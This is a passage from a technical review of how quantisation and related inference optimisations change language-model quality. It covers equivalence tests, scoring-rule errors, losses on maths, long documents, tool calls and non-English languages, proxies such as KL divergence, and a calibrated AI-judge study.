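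Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. Requiring a model to pass on every task doesn't raise the risk of passing it wrongly, but a harmless optimisation can easily fail. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tasks has only a 26% chance of passing them all. Pooling the questions from all tasks avoids this but can hide a serious loss on one of them. If 500 of the 10,000 pooled questions test coding, a 10-point drop in the coding score lowers the pooled score by only 0.5 points. An operator who depends on one task therefore needs enough questions on that task to test it separately.

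### Checking the scoring rule first

All of these calculations assume that each answer was marked correctly, but the software that extracts the answers can make mistakes. GSM8K's standard setup in a widely used evaluation program has two extraction rules. Singh found that the strict rule rejected answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B had written with a dollar sign, such as "\$18" where it expected "18". It discarded 617 of 1,000 replies, 336 of which another extractor marked correct. Changing the rule raised the reported accuracy on the same replies from 0.232 to 0.566.

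Other settings changed about as many results as quantisation did. On 200 GSM8K questions, turning off the chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, flipped 32% of the full-precision model's results. Quantising the model to 4 bits flipped an average of 29% across ten versions. This is one small model on a short test, but it is a good reason to run both models with identical settings and publish those settings.

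Even with identical settings, a bad scoring rule can bias the comparison in either direction. If quantisation makes the model write "\$18" slightly more often, a strict rule will make a change in formatting look like a loss of mathematical ability. If the rule rejects most of both models' answers, those questions can't flip. The flip rate falls, the confidence interval narrows, and the equivalence test becomes easier to pass. Kübler and colleagues left a maths benchmark out of their 70B tests because a parsing problem gave even the reference model a score close to zero. Its 5,000 questions would have added almost no information.

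An operator can guard against this by reading a sample of the rejected answers and by also testing a version of the model known to be damaged, such as one quantised to 2 bits. If the damaged version also passes, the test can't detect a loss.

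## Which tasks lose quality when general benchmarks stay level?

Competition mathematics, code, retrieval from long documents, tool calls and some languages other than English lose the most quality, mainly at 4 bits or fewer. At 8 bits, average losses are usually about a point or less. At 4 bits, they range from nothing to 59 points, depending on the model, the quantisation method and the task.

### The evidence that careful quantisation is safe

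*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. The evaluations covered 8-bit weights and activations, in floating-point and integer formats, and 4-bit integer weights with 16-bit activations. On two collections of academic benchmarks, the quantised models kept about 99% of the 16-bit average, and none kept less than 96%. The table shows how scores changed when weights went from 16 bits to 4 bits, the lowest precision tested.

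| Task | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 77.8 → 76.3 | 86.4 → 85.7 | 87.7 → 88.0 |
| Hard maths (MATH level 5) | 15.7 → 14.8 | 26.1 → 24.4 | 38.9 → 37.6 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 30.8 → 28.8 | 48.1 → 47.2 | 59.7 → 59.3 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 67.3 → 67.1 | 79.7 → 80.5 | 86.8 → 85.1 |
| Long documents (RULER) | 82.8 → 81.1 | 83.3 → 82.2 | not tested |

The largest change on HumanEval, 1.7 points, is about three of its 164 problems.

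These results depend on careful tuning. The 8-bit integer version of the 70B model lost noticeable accuracy until Kurtić and colleagues added SmoothQuant. With 8-bit integers, the 405B model dropped 10 points in an earlier study but 0.7 points with their recipe. They work at Red Hat, which publishes quantised models, so they had the skill and the motive to make quantisation look good. They didn't test a quantised KV cache or languages other than English.

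*Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026), a smaller test on a much newer model, compared the 55 GB 16-bit model with compressed versions, keeping the KV cache at 16 bits. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, a 17 GB 4-bit version matched the full model and a 2-bit version did noticeably worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the 4-bit score was within noise of the original and the 2-bit score was slightly lower. A 1-bit version scored about as well as guessing, and did worse with longer reasoning.

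At the 12% flip rate typical of published comparisons, a test with 89 tasks can only rule out losses larger than about 11 points. The Terminal-Bench result therefore makes a collapse at 4 bits unlikely, but the loss could still be several points.

### Mathematics, science and code

Quality falls more on harder problems. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. The table gives the paper's results for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, with its weights quantised using AWQ. The standard errors treat the two runs as independent, so they are probably somewhat too large.

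| Benchmark | Problems | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Loss at 3 bits (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 120 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 30.0 | 15.0 (6.2) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 268 | 35.5 | 35.8 | 25.4 | 10.1 (4.0) |
| MATH-500 (mixed maths) | 500 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 4.8 (1.7) |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 1,319 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 89.0 | 2.4 (1.2) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 1.5 (5.0) |

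An operator who tested the 3-bit model only on GSM8K would see a loss of about 2 points and miss the 15-point loss on AIME. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports almost the same contrast for a 7-billion-weight model with 3-bit GPTQ, which fell from 45.6% to 30.0% on AIME but only from 91.1% to 90.1% on GSM8K. In the same experiments, the 4-bit version scored 8 points higher than the original on GPQA. Quantisation is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of science, so the gain mostly reflects the noise in a test of this size.

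The same pattern appears in evidence favourable to quantisation. Kurtić and colleagues tested six reasoning models at 4 bits, with 20 attempts per question. On average, the models lost 2.5 points on AIME, 1.5 on GPQA Diamond and 0.5 on MATH-500. Most individual losses were within noise, but all six models lost accuracy on both AIME and GPQA Diamond. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, fell from 30.1% to 24.6% on AIME.

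Mathematics probably loses quality because its solutions depend on long chains of steps. If quantisation adds a 0.5% chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step, a 5-step solution goes wrong about 2.5% of the time and a 50-step solution about 22%. Liu and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped quantised models less than 16-bit ones, and they speculate that accumulating errors are the reason.

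Long chains of reasoning can't fully explain the losses on science questions. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models of about 2 and 4 billion weights in eight languages. The models used nf4, a 4-bit format that needs no calibration data and spaces its 16 levels to suit normally distributed weights. The average loss was about 7.5 points in chemistry and physics but 3.7 in law and psychology. Soualhi attributes the difference to multi-step reasoning, but the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any steps. Near-ties between the options seem at least as likely a cause, since a model that can't work out the answer has little reason to prefer one option strongly.

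One wrong token can stop a program from running, but an agent that can run its code may find and repair the mistake, which makes the effect on the final score harder to predict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four coding models 115 competition problems, three times each, with up to five chances to run code. They compared 16-bit models with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions and found no significant loss after correcting for eight comparisons. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ, losing almost a quarter of its successes, and the test was too small to rule out a real loss ($p$ = 0.051 when they treated each problem as one unit).

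The models also reached their answers differently. At 16 bits, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved problems 17 times without running code and 10 times after running it. With AWQ, the counts were 0 and 25. The total fell only from 27 to 25, but an agent that runs code on every problem takes longer. These counts don't show whether the AWQ version wrote worse first drafts, because it may have started testing drafts that were already correct. An operator who doesn't let the model run code would need to test that setting separately.

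### Long documents

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, on 9,700 examples. Three of the five benchmarks used long inputs, and in the other two the models wrote biographies or short stories. The average loss across all five benchmarks was below 1 point for both 8-bit methods. For the 4-bit methods, it was 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with nf4.

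The large losses were in retrieval, where the model has to find a planted fact in a long text. At 128,000 tokens, 4-bit methods lost up to 23 points, averaged across the models. The worst single result was a 59-point loss for Llama-3.1-70B with nf4 on a retrieval test in 26 languages. Qwen-2.5-72B, which is almost the same size, gained 0.6 points with the same method on the same test. With 50 questions for each combination of language, task and length, chance can't explain a gap that large, but the cause could be Llama's weights or a fault in the software that quantised them.

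A 59-point loss in one of five models adds almost 12 points to the average loss, so that one model probably accounts for much of the 14-point average loss that nf4 caused in widely used languages other than English.

Small errors can make retrieval fail because the model must pick out one passage among tens of thousands of tokens, which may include deliberately similar passages, and then copy it exactly. In one version of the test, the planted fact is a long random identifier, and a single wrong character makes the answer wrong. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in the way the model encodes each token's position could also contribute by accumulating over a long text.

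Two of their other tests show how a score can hide or misrepresent a loss in quality. In one, the models judged pairs of claims about whole novels. The 16-bit models averaged about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. In the other, the models wrote biographies, and any reply without a checkable claim scored zero. With nf4, the share of such replies from Llama-3.1-70B rose from 29% to 52%. Much of the drop in its factuality score therefore came from replies with no checkable claims, which some users would prefer to replies with false ones.

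### Tool calls and structured output

An agent's tool call must name a function that exists and supply its arguments in the right format. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* using τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer over many turns. They ran ten combinations of model and subject area at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Final scores didn't change significantly in any combination, but in two of them the 4-bit agent made significantly more calls to tools it didn't have.

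The worse case was Gemma-4-31B giving phone support with 4-bit AWQ-style weights. Its scores before and after, 66.7% and 65.4%, were equivalent within a margin of 7.5 points, but the share of its tool calls that named an unavailable tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3% (95% interval for the increase, 14.0 to 23.6 points).

The score stayed level because τ²-bench allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation, so the agent had chances to recover. When Jang and colleagues counted every conversation with more than two failed calls as a failure, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit agents grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. They recounted existing conversations instead of running new ones under the stricter limit, so the exact figure is uncertain. But many real systems allow few retries, and some actions, such as sending a payment, are hard to undo.

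Near-ties between the model's options explain which mistakes became more common. Almost all the unavailable tools that the 4-bit agent called were real functions on the customer's phone, such as the airplane mode switch, and the 16-bit agent sometimes called them too. Only 3 of the 4-bit agent's 1,646 calls to unavailable tools used a name that the 16-bit agent had never used. Qwen3.6-27B called unavailable tools in 0.4% of its calls at 16 bits and 0.5% at 4 bits.

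An operator can therefore check for risk before quantising by measuring how often the 16-bit model already makes a particular mistake. A high rate signals risk, but doesn't always lead to a large increase. A second Gemma model started at 19.3% and rose only to 23.1%, which wasn't significant. The problem can also be easy to fix. When Jang and colleagues showed the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B agent the list of valid tools after each failed call, its rate of wrong tool names fell to 2.9% and its score rose to 71.3%.

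Results for structured output depend heavily on how strictly the software reads it. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models on 20 tasks in which a tool temporarily fails. With one prompt, the recovery rate of Llama-3.1-8B was 28.3 points higher at 8-bit than at 4-bit. When Hu scored the same logs with a strict parser, the 4-bit version led by 15 points, because the 8-bit version broke the format rules far more often. The reversal came entirely from the scoring rule, though 20 tasks are too few to say which version is better.

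*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish, from 8 bits down to 2. All three broke down below 3 bits, but their typical errors differed. Even at 8 bits, two of them often failed because they returned the right value in the wrong format. A program can repair many such errors, so they matter less than wrong values.

### Languages other than English

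*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) tested Cohere models in up to 23 languages, averaging most results over five runs. With 4-bit GPTQ weights, the 35-billion-parameter Command model's average score outside English fell by 2.8%. On translated grade-school maths problems, its score outside English fell by 13.1%, from 49.8 to 43.3, while its English score fell by 2.2%. On the same test, the 103-billion-parameter model lost more in English (4.4%) than in other languages (3.0%).

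They also found larger losses in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. For the 103B model with 4-bit weights and one scale per column, the average loss was 1.9% in those languages and 0.7% in Latin-script ones. Giving each small group of weights its own scale reduced the losses to 0.7% and 0.4%.

Later studies don't consistently show that quantisation hurts non-Latin scripts more. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) found that 3-bit weights raised perplexity most in non-Latin scripts. But Mekala and colleagues found no consistent pattern, as GPTQ hurt non-Latin scripts slightly more and nf4 hurt Latin ones more. In Soualhi's tests, the larger Gemma model lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 3.9 in Hindi, while the larger Qwen model lost 2.7 in Arabic and nothing in English. Soualhi also describes the Qwen model as collapsing in Hindi, but it scored only 3.6% there before quantisation,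 below the 10% expected from guessing.

How well the model handles the language may be a better guide. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) tested translation between English and 55 languages with five models, and found that the languages with the lowest scores at 16 bits lost the most. When Llama-3.1-8B translated into English with nf4 weights, its score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, fell by 0.3 points for French and 1.5 for Japanese, but by 7.7 for Bengali and 9.7 for Malayalam. Models with 32 and 70 billion weights rarely lost more than a point. COMET points aren't strictly comparable between languages, but that probably doesn't fully explain differences this large.

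A model with little training in a language probably predicts the next word with lower confidence, so its top candidates are more often close in probability. Its tokeniser may also split each word into more pieces, which gives the model more chances to make an error.

Calibrating in the user's language has made little difference at 4 bits. Marie and Fujita compared English and Bengali calibration for one 4-bit format, and scores changed by no more than 0.2 points, though matching the language did help at 2 bits. In *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), average scores on three multilingual benchmarks differed by at most 0.7 points between English and French calibration, less than the standard errors. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no significant benefit from non-English calibration for Llama-3.3-70B, and no greater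 loss in other languages than in English.

Marchisio and colleagues argue that automatic tests severely understate the damage from quantisation. In their best-known comparison, 4-bit weights lowered the 103B model's Japanese results by 1.7% on automatic tests and 16.0% in human ratings. These percentages measure different things. The 16.0% is the relative drop from 50%, the share of comparisons each of two equal models would win, to the 42% that the quantised model won. With 150 prompts, the 95% interval for that 42% runs from about 34% to 50%. Raters also marked French down by 16.6%, but they slightly preferred the quantised model's Japanese on an easier set of prompts. The human ratings suggest losses that the automatic tests missed, but they can't show that the true loss was ten times larger.

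### Instruction following and social bias

Instruction following has lost the least quality. IFEval scores fell by at most 1.5 points in the 4-bit Llama models, and Migdał found no change down to 2 bits on IFBench, a harder test of the same kind. Many different replies can satisfy an instruction such as "use fewer than 100 words", so a changed token often does no harm.

The main exception is a story-writing test in which Mekala and colleagues gave models 9, 23 or 39 constraints, with 150 stories per model. FP8 lowered the share of constraints met by 1.8 percentage points, a significant loss that grew with the number of constraints. 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ raised the share slightly. Mekala and colleagues call the FP8 result unexpected. GPT-4o marked the stories, so an operator should confirm the result using constraints that a program can check.

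Social bias is the clearest case of individual answers changing while the overall score stays level. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) quantised ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights in five ways each and collected 5.1 million responses on 13 datasets. Up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased, even where the overall bias score didn't change significantly.

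The 21% comes from a set of multi-turn conversations in which another model, Llama Guard, classified the replies. Some of those flips may be classification errors, because Llama Guard was imprecise on two of the four open-ended datasets. On two datasets with fixed answer options, which need no classifier, 13 to 14% of responses flipped.

Uncertainty was again the main cause of changed answers. When a model had spread its probability widely over the options, 10 to 20% of its answers changed, compared with fewer than 2% on most datasets when it was nearly certain. Training models to be less certain led to more changed answers, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone. Answers from the 4-bit models changed 4 to 6 times as often as those from the 8-bit models.

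Bias didn't increase overall. After correction for multiple tests, 11.4% of the aggregate scores changed significantly, about equally often in each direction. But bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. Chance probably exaggerated these figures, because they are the most extreme of a very large number of comparisons. An operator whose model makes decisions about people should still report results for each group, because opposite changes can cancel out in the aggregate score.

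### Why the studies disagree

The favourable and unfavourable studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mekala and colleagues used the same FP8 and 4-bit GPTQ versions of Llama 3.1 as Kurtić and colleagues, but the worst result in the Mekala study came from nf4, which the Kurtić study didn't test. The Mekala study also reported results at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, while the Kurtić study averaged RULER scores over lengths from 4,000 to 128,000. If six lengths count equally, the 70B model's average loss of 1.1 points could come entirely from a 6.6-point loss at the longest length.

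The quantisation method can matter as much as the bit width. In the 103B Command model, 4-bit weights lowered scores on maths in languages other than English by 8.8% with one scale per column, but by 2.9% with GPTQ and a scale for each group. Several studies with unfavourable results used nf4, which is popular because it needs no calibration and common software applies it by default. Their results are a good reason to test nf4 carefully, but they are weaker evidence about well-tuned GPTQ or AWQ.

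Small models usually lose more. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025), a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights lost more than 60% of its accuracy on maths after quantisation, but one with 7 billion lost only 2 to 3%. Larger models aren't reliably safe, however. The 59-point retrieval loss was in a 70B model, and Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models, although the largest they tested had only 14 billion weights. Training may matter too. With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME, while a model of the same size trained on another model's answers lost 10. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only six answers out of 120.

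A large model with well-tested 8-bit quantisation is unlikely to become seriously worse at ordinary tasks, so a modest test of the operator's most important work should be enough. At 4 bits, published average scores are a poor substitute for testing the quantised model itself on the hardest prompts, longest documents and least common languages it will handle. Below 4 bits, it is safer to assume that quality has dropped until a test shows otherwise.

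### Building a test from an operator's own traffic

Public benchmarks rarely match an operator's mix of requests, but a test built from recorded traffic does. The following procedure avoids most of the problems described above.

1. **Sample by type.** Divide the logs by task, language, prompt length and whether the model called a tool, then draw requests at random within each group. Remove personal data and duplicates. Keep requests that users abandoned or repeated, since a sample of successful requests would leave out the hard ones.

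2. **Add rare but costly cases.** If refunds make up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 requests contains only about ten. Draw several hundred refund requests separately, using the flip rate to set the exact number. If the logs contain too few, write more and label them as synthetic.

3. **Decide how to score each type before running anything.** Use a program where possible: run the code, compare the extracted value or check the final state of a database. Score structured output with the parser used in production, and record separately whether the content was right. Where no program can decide, have people compare the two replies without knowing which model wrote each.

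4. **Check that the test can show a loss.** Run the reference model first. Replace tasks on which it scores close to chance, and add harder ones where it gets nearly everything right.

5. **Change only the optimisation.** Keep the system prompt, chat template, tool definitions, temperature, length limit and software version the same for both models. Test a quantised KV cache separately from quantised weights before combining them. Save the exact model files as well, since publishers may replace them. The publisher of Migdał's quantised files did so a week before the results came out.

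6. **Test agents under production limits.** Run them in a sandbox with the same number of retries that the real system allows. If another model plays the user, keep that model unchanged, as Jang and colleagues did. Record each kind of failed call and the number of steps as well as the final result.

7. **Report each group separately.** A pooled score would hide a serious loss on refunds, so set a margin for them before the test, and don't let a good total override a failure there.

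## Can cheap proxies or an AI judge stand in for a task score?

Testing a model on real tasks is slow because the model has to generate every reply and someone has to supply the right answers. Engineers therefore often use quicker substitutes. Some measure how far optimisation has shifted the model's next-token probabilities. These measures reliably detect a badly damaged model but are a poor guide to which tasks it now does worse. Having a second language model judge the replies comes closer to measuring quality, provided that someone first measures the judge's errors.

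### Four measures and what they cost

In the table, $p_t(x)$ is the reference model's probability for token $x$ at position $t$ of a text, $q_t(x)$ is the optimised model's, $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next, and $N$ is the number of positions.

| Measure | Formula | Value if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \ln q_t(x_t)\right)$ | the reference model's perplexity |
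| KL divergence | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \sum_x p_t(x)\ln\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$ | 0 |
| Token agreement | share of positions where both models have the same top token | 100% |
| Expected acceptance rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \sum_x \min(p_t(x), q_t(x))$ | 1 |

Suppose the reference model gives three tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the optimised model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. KL divergence is 0.023 and the expected acceptance rate is 0.9. The models still agree on the top token, A. Perplexity gets worse if the next token in the text is A but improves if it is B, even though the optimised model has moved away from the reference. These gains and losses can cancel out in perplexity, but not in KL divergence.

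All four measures take little compute because the model only has to read existing text, which it can do in parallel, as in prefill. Perplexity requires only the text and the optimised model, while the other three also require the reference model's output at every position. llama.cpp's *Perplexity* documentation page lists the size of this output for Llama 3 as 37 GiB on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. For a newer model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, Nikolić and colleagues calculate that one position takes about 485 KB. Keeping only the 60 most likely tokens cuts that to 480 bytes, so a million positions take less than half a gigabyte instead of about 500 gigabytes.

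The llama.cpp page also gives results for Llama 3 8B in several of the program's formats.

| Format | Rise in perplexity | KL divergence | Token agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.04% | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| 6-bit | 0.3% | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| 4-bit | 2.8% | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| 2-bit | 56% | 0.445 | 71.1% |

### What the proxies do well

These measures can detect changes far too small for a benchmark to show. At 8 bits, the rise in perplexity was less than three times its uncertainty, while the KL divergence was more than 200 times its uncertainty. Part of that divergence came from rounding the saved scores to fit them on disk. Proxies also need no answer key, so an operator can compute them on any text, including recorded traffic.

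Very small KL values are sensitive to numerical precision. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that converting a model's scores from FP16 to BF16 before the calculation changed the KL divergence of 8-bit models by 31 to 124%. At 3 and 4 bits, where the divergence is much larger, the precision of the KL calculation itself hardly mattered.

Helcig and colleagues use this sensitivity to separate two standards that people often confuse. A quantised model is *task-lossless* if its benchmark accuracy stays within the reference model's own sampling variation, which in practice meant keeping at least 99% of the average score. It is *distribution-lossless* if its next-token distribution is practically indistinguishable from the original, for which they required an expected acceptance rate of 0.985 to 0.99, depending on the model. A 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B made with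 a method called QTIP met the first standard, with 99.9% of its average benchmark score, but its expected acceptance rate of 0.954 fell well short of the second.

The same sensitivity makes it possible to choose a bit width for each layer. Helcig and colleagues start with every group of layers at 8 bits. They switch the groups to a lower width one at a time, in random order, and record the change in KL divergence and expected acceptance rate each time. Averaging these changes over many random orders gives the degradation from storing each group at each width. An optimiser then finds the combination with the least degradation for a given average width, and a search finds the smallest average width that still meets the target.

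These measurements take about 15 hours on one NVIDIA A6000 for a model with 8 billion weights. Benchmarks couldn't replace the proxies here, because switching one group usually changes a score by much less than its sampling error. Having more bit widths to choose from saves memory. Qwen3-32B needed an average of 4.98 bits to reach a rate of 0.99, but 5.74 bits when it could use only 4 and 8.

They also use KL divergence to predict benchmark scores. For small changes, they found that the share of the score a model keeps falls roughly in a straight line:

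$$\text{share of score kept} \approx 1 - \alpha \times \text{KL divergence}$$

One benchmark run is enough to estimate $\alpha$. For example, if a 4-bit model has a KL divergence of 0.03 and keeps 97% of the original model's score, $\alpha$ is 1, so keeping 99% requires a divergence of at most 0.01. In a separate experiment, increasing amounts of random noise were added to the weights of six models. Accuracy held steady while the divergence stayed below 0.01, then fell sooner in maths and code than in retrieval.

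KL divergence and expected acceptance rate can rank models differently by how close they are to the original. A 7.74-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B was closer than a 5.59-bit version by KL divergence (0.0020 against 0.0039, where lower is closer), but further away by acceptance rate (0.981 against 0.994, where higher is closer). When a probability shifts slightly, the acceptance rate falls in proportion to the shift, while KL divergence grows with roughly its square. The acceptance rate is therefore more affected by many small shifts than KL divergence, which gives more weight to a few large ones.

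### Where the proxies stop working

Proxies are weakest at separating versions that all look good, which is the choice operators mostly face. Nikolić and colleagues compared 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions, benchmark scores tended to fall as KL divergence rose, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral versions closest to the reference model, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was significant. Perplexity and token agreement did no better. In this group, KL divergence still tracked how many answers flipped, but not whether the flips were improvements.

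KL divergence did not help predict which model version would solve a problem, even when it was measured on the test prompts themselves. On programming problems that only one of two Qwen versions solved, the version with the lower divergence on that problem was the one that solved it 42 to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

This evidence has weaknesses. Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the close group where the correlation stopped being significant, which is partly circular, though they got the same result when they instead selected versions that kept at least 99% of the reference score. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, and benchmark noise could hide a real trend among models this similar. If so, those benchmarks can't rank the versions either, and an operator needs a larger test or can choose by size and speed. The researchers also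 have an interest in the result, since all are affiliated with ByteShape, which publishes quantised models. The programming comparison compared one of ByteShape's models with versions from other publishers.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) found partial support for perplexity as a proxy in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. They quantised the activations of four small models, mostly to 4 bits, and tested how well the models answered factual questions from memory. In 33 of 34 comparisons between settings of the same model, the setting that raised perplexity more also lost more accuracy. These settings did much more damage than those in Nikolić's close group, which probably explains why perplexity could rank them.

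But perplexity understated the loss. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16%, while accuracy on the factual questions fell by 10 to 23%. The models mostly lost rare facts. A fact that none of the other three models got right was six to eight times as likely to be lost as one that all three got right. Ordinary text consists mainly of common patterns, so losing rare facts barely affects its perplexity.

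Other comparisons show how much the link with perplexity depends on the task:

- *Word knowledge.* *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a twelvefold difference in how many definitions of rare words two heavily quantised models lost, although their perplexity had risen by similar amounts.
- *Finance.* In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), perplexity ranked compressed models correctly for classifying financial text but not for answering numerical questions. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ and did worse on every numerical test.
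- *Multiple choice.* *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found that the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on one benchmark to 0.20 on another. Accuracy depends only on which option scores highest. If compression makes every option equally less likely, perplexity gets worse and accuracy stays the same.

### Kaplan's calibrated judge

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, September 2026) compared several kinds of optimisation on one scale. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (complete and correct), seeing only the prompt and the reply. The 220 prompts asked for 40 explanations in English, 40 explanations in Chinese, 60 short Python functions, and solutions to 40 arithmetic word problems and 40 harder problems (27 in mathematics and 13 in programming).

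The design treats the judge as a measuring instrument that needs calibrating:

1. **Two reference samples.** The unoptimised model answered each prompt twice, and every optimised reply's score is its rating minus the average of those two. The two samples come from the same distribution, so their expected difference is zero however biased the judge is. On Qwen2.5-7B, the measured difference was −0.05 points (95% interval −0.18 to 0.08).
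2. **A second control with no true effect.** Strict speculative decoding preserves the full model's output distribution, so its score should also be zero. Unlike a plain repeat, it runs through the experiment's drafting and caching code, and a fault there would show up as a change in quality. Kaplan found two such faults during development.
3. **Known losses.** Two versions used early exit, which skips the model's later layers. They had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests, so a working instrument should detect them.
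4. **A margin fixed in advance.** Kaplan set the margin for equivalence at 0.3 points before the run.

The early-exit versions ran 15 of Qwen's 28 layers and estimated the missing cache entries. One of them also recomputed the latest entries every 16 tokens to get exact values. The 4-bit version used nf4 and the 3-bit version used HQQ, another method that needs no calibration data. Relaxed speculative decoding used lenience with $\ell = 0.2$. The table gives the average change in rating.

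| Version | All | English prose | Python | Arithmetic | Chinese prose | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | | |
| Strict speculative decoding | +0.05 | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.14 | +0.16 |
| Relaxed speculative decoding | −0.02 | −0.09 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.31 | +0.21 |
| 4-bit weights | +0.01 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.16 | +0.24 |
| 3-bit weights | −0.70 | −0.46 | −0.84 | −0.09 | −0.91 | −1.11 |
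| Early exit, recomputed cache | −1.07 | −0.69 | −1.02 | −0.44 | −0.66 | −2.54 |
| Early exit | −1.67 | −1.16 | −1.62 | −1.24 | −1.04 | −3.29 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | | |
| Strict speculative decoding | −0.14 | −0.01 | −0.09 | +0.04 | −0.20 | −0.46 |
| 4-bit weights | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 3-bit weights | −1.84 | −1.49 | −3.11 | −0.09 | −2.02 | −1.86 |

Overall, the 4-bit versions of both models were equivalent to the originals. The 3-bit versions were clearly worse, and the same 3-bit method degraded Llama more than twice as much as Qwen. The damage was greatest on hard problems for Qwen and on Python for Llama.

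Relaxed speculative decoding was also equivalent overall, although similar rules did serious harm in other studies. Its output mostly followed the drafter, which here was the 4-bit version of the same model and already about as good as the original.

The instrument detected both known losses and put them in the right order, but each loss was much larger than in the earlier tests. Kaplan attributes this to the use of sampling instead of greedy decoding and to the addition of hard problems.

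The data don't fully support Kaplan's conclusion that 4-bit weights were indistinguishable from full precision in every domain. With 40 prompts, the intervals for Qwen on Chinese and on hard problems extended beyond the 0.3-point margin. For Llama, only arithmetic passed the equivalence test on its own. The results show no sign of a loss from 4-bit weights in these domains, but they can't rule out one larger than the margin.

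The margin also allows more errors than its size suggests. A reply with a clear factual or logical error is rated 4. If one reply in ten fell from 7 to 4, the average would drop by exactly 0.3. The lower end of the interval for Qwen's overall 4-bit score was −0.10, which would correspond to about one such drop in every thirty replies.

### Why the proxies misranked the damage

Kaplan also measured the expected acceptance rate on the 3-bit Qwen model's replies, which was 0.95 on arithmetic, 0.84 on English prose and 0.81 on Chinese. The rate correctly identified arithmetic as safe and Chinese as risky but misranked the rest. It was lower on English prose than on hard problems, yet prose lost 0.46 points and hard problems lost 1.11. Across the 220 replies, the rank correlation between acceptance rate and loss of quality was only 0.19, and for Llama it was 0.25.

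These measures show how much token probabilities have changed, regardless of what the tokens mean. They can give the same score to a changed word in an explanation, which is often harmless, and a changed digit in a proof, which usually makes the proof wrong.

In an earlier experiment with the same Qwen model, Kaplan replaced single tokens with plausible alternatives. Changing a digit altered the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for punctuation. The model had been almost equally confident about digits (0.999) and punctuation (0.989), so a rule based on confidence would treat the two alike.

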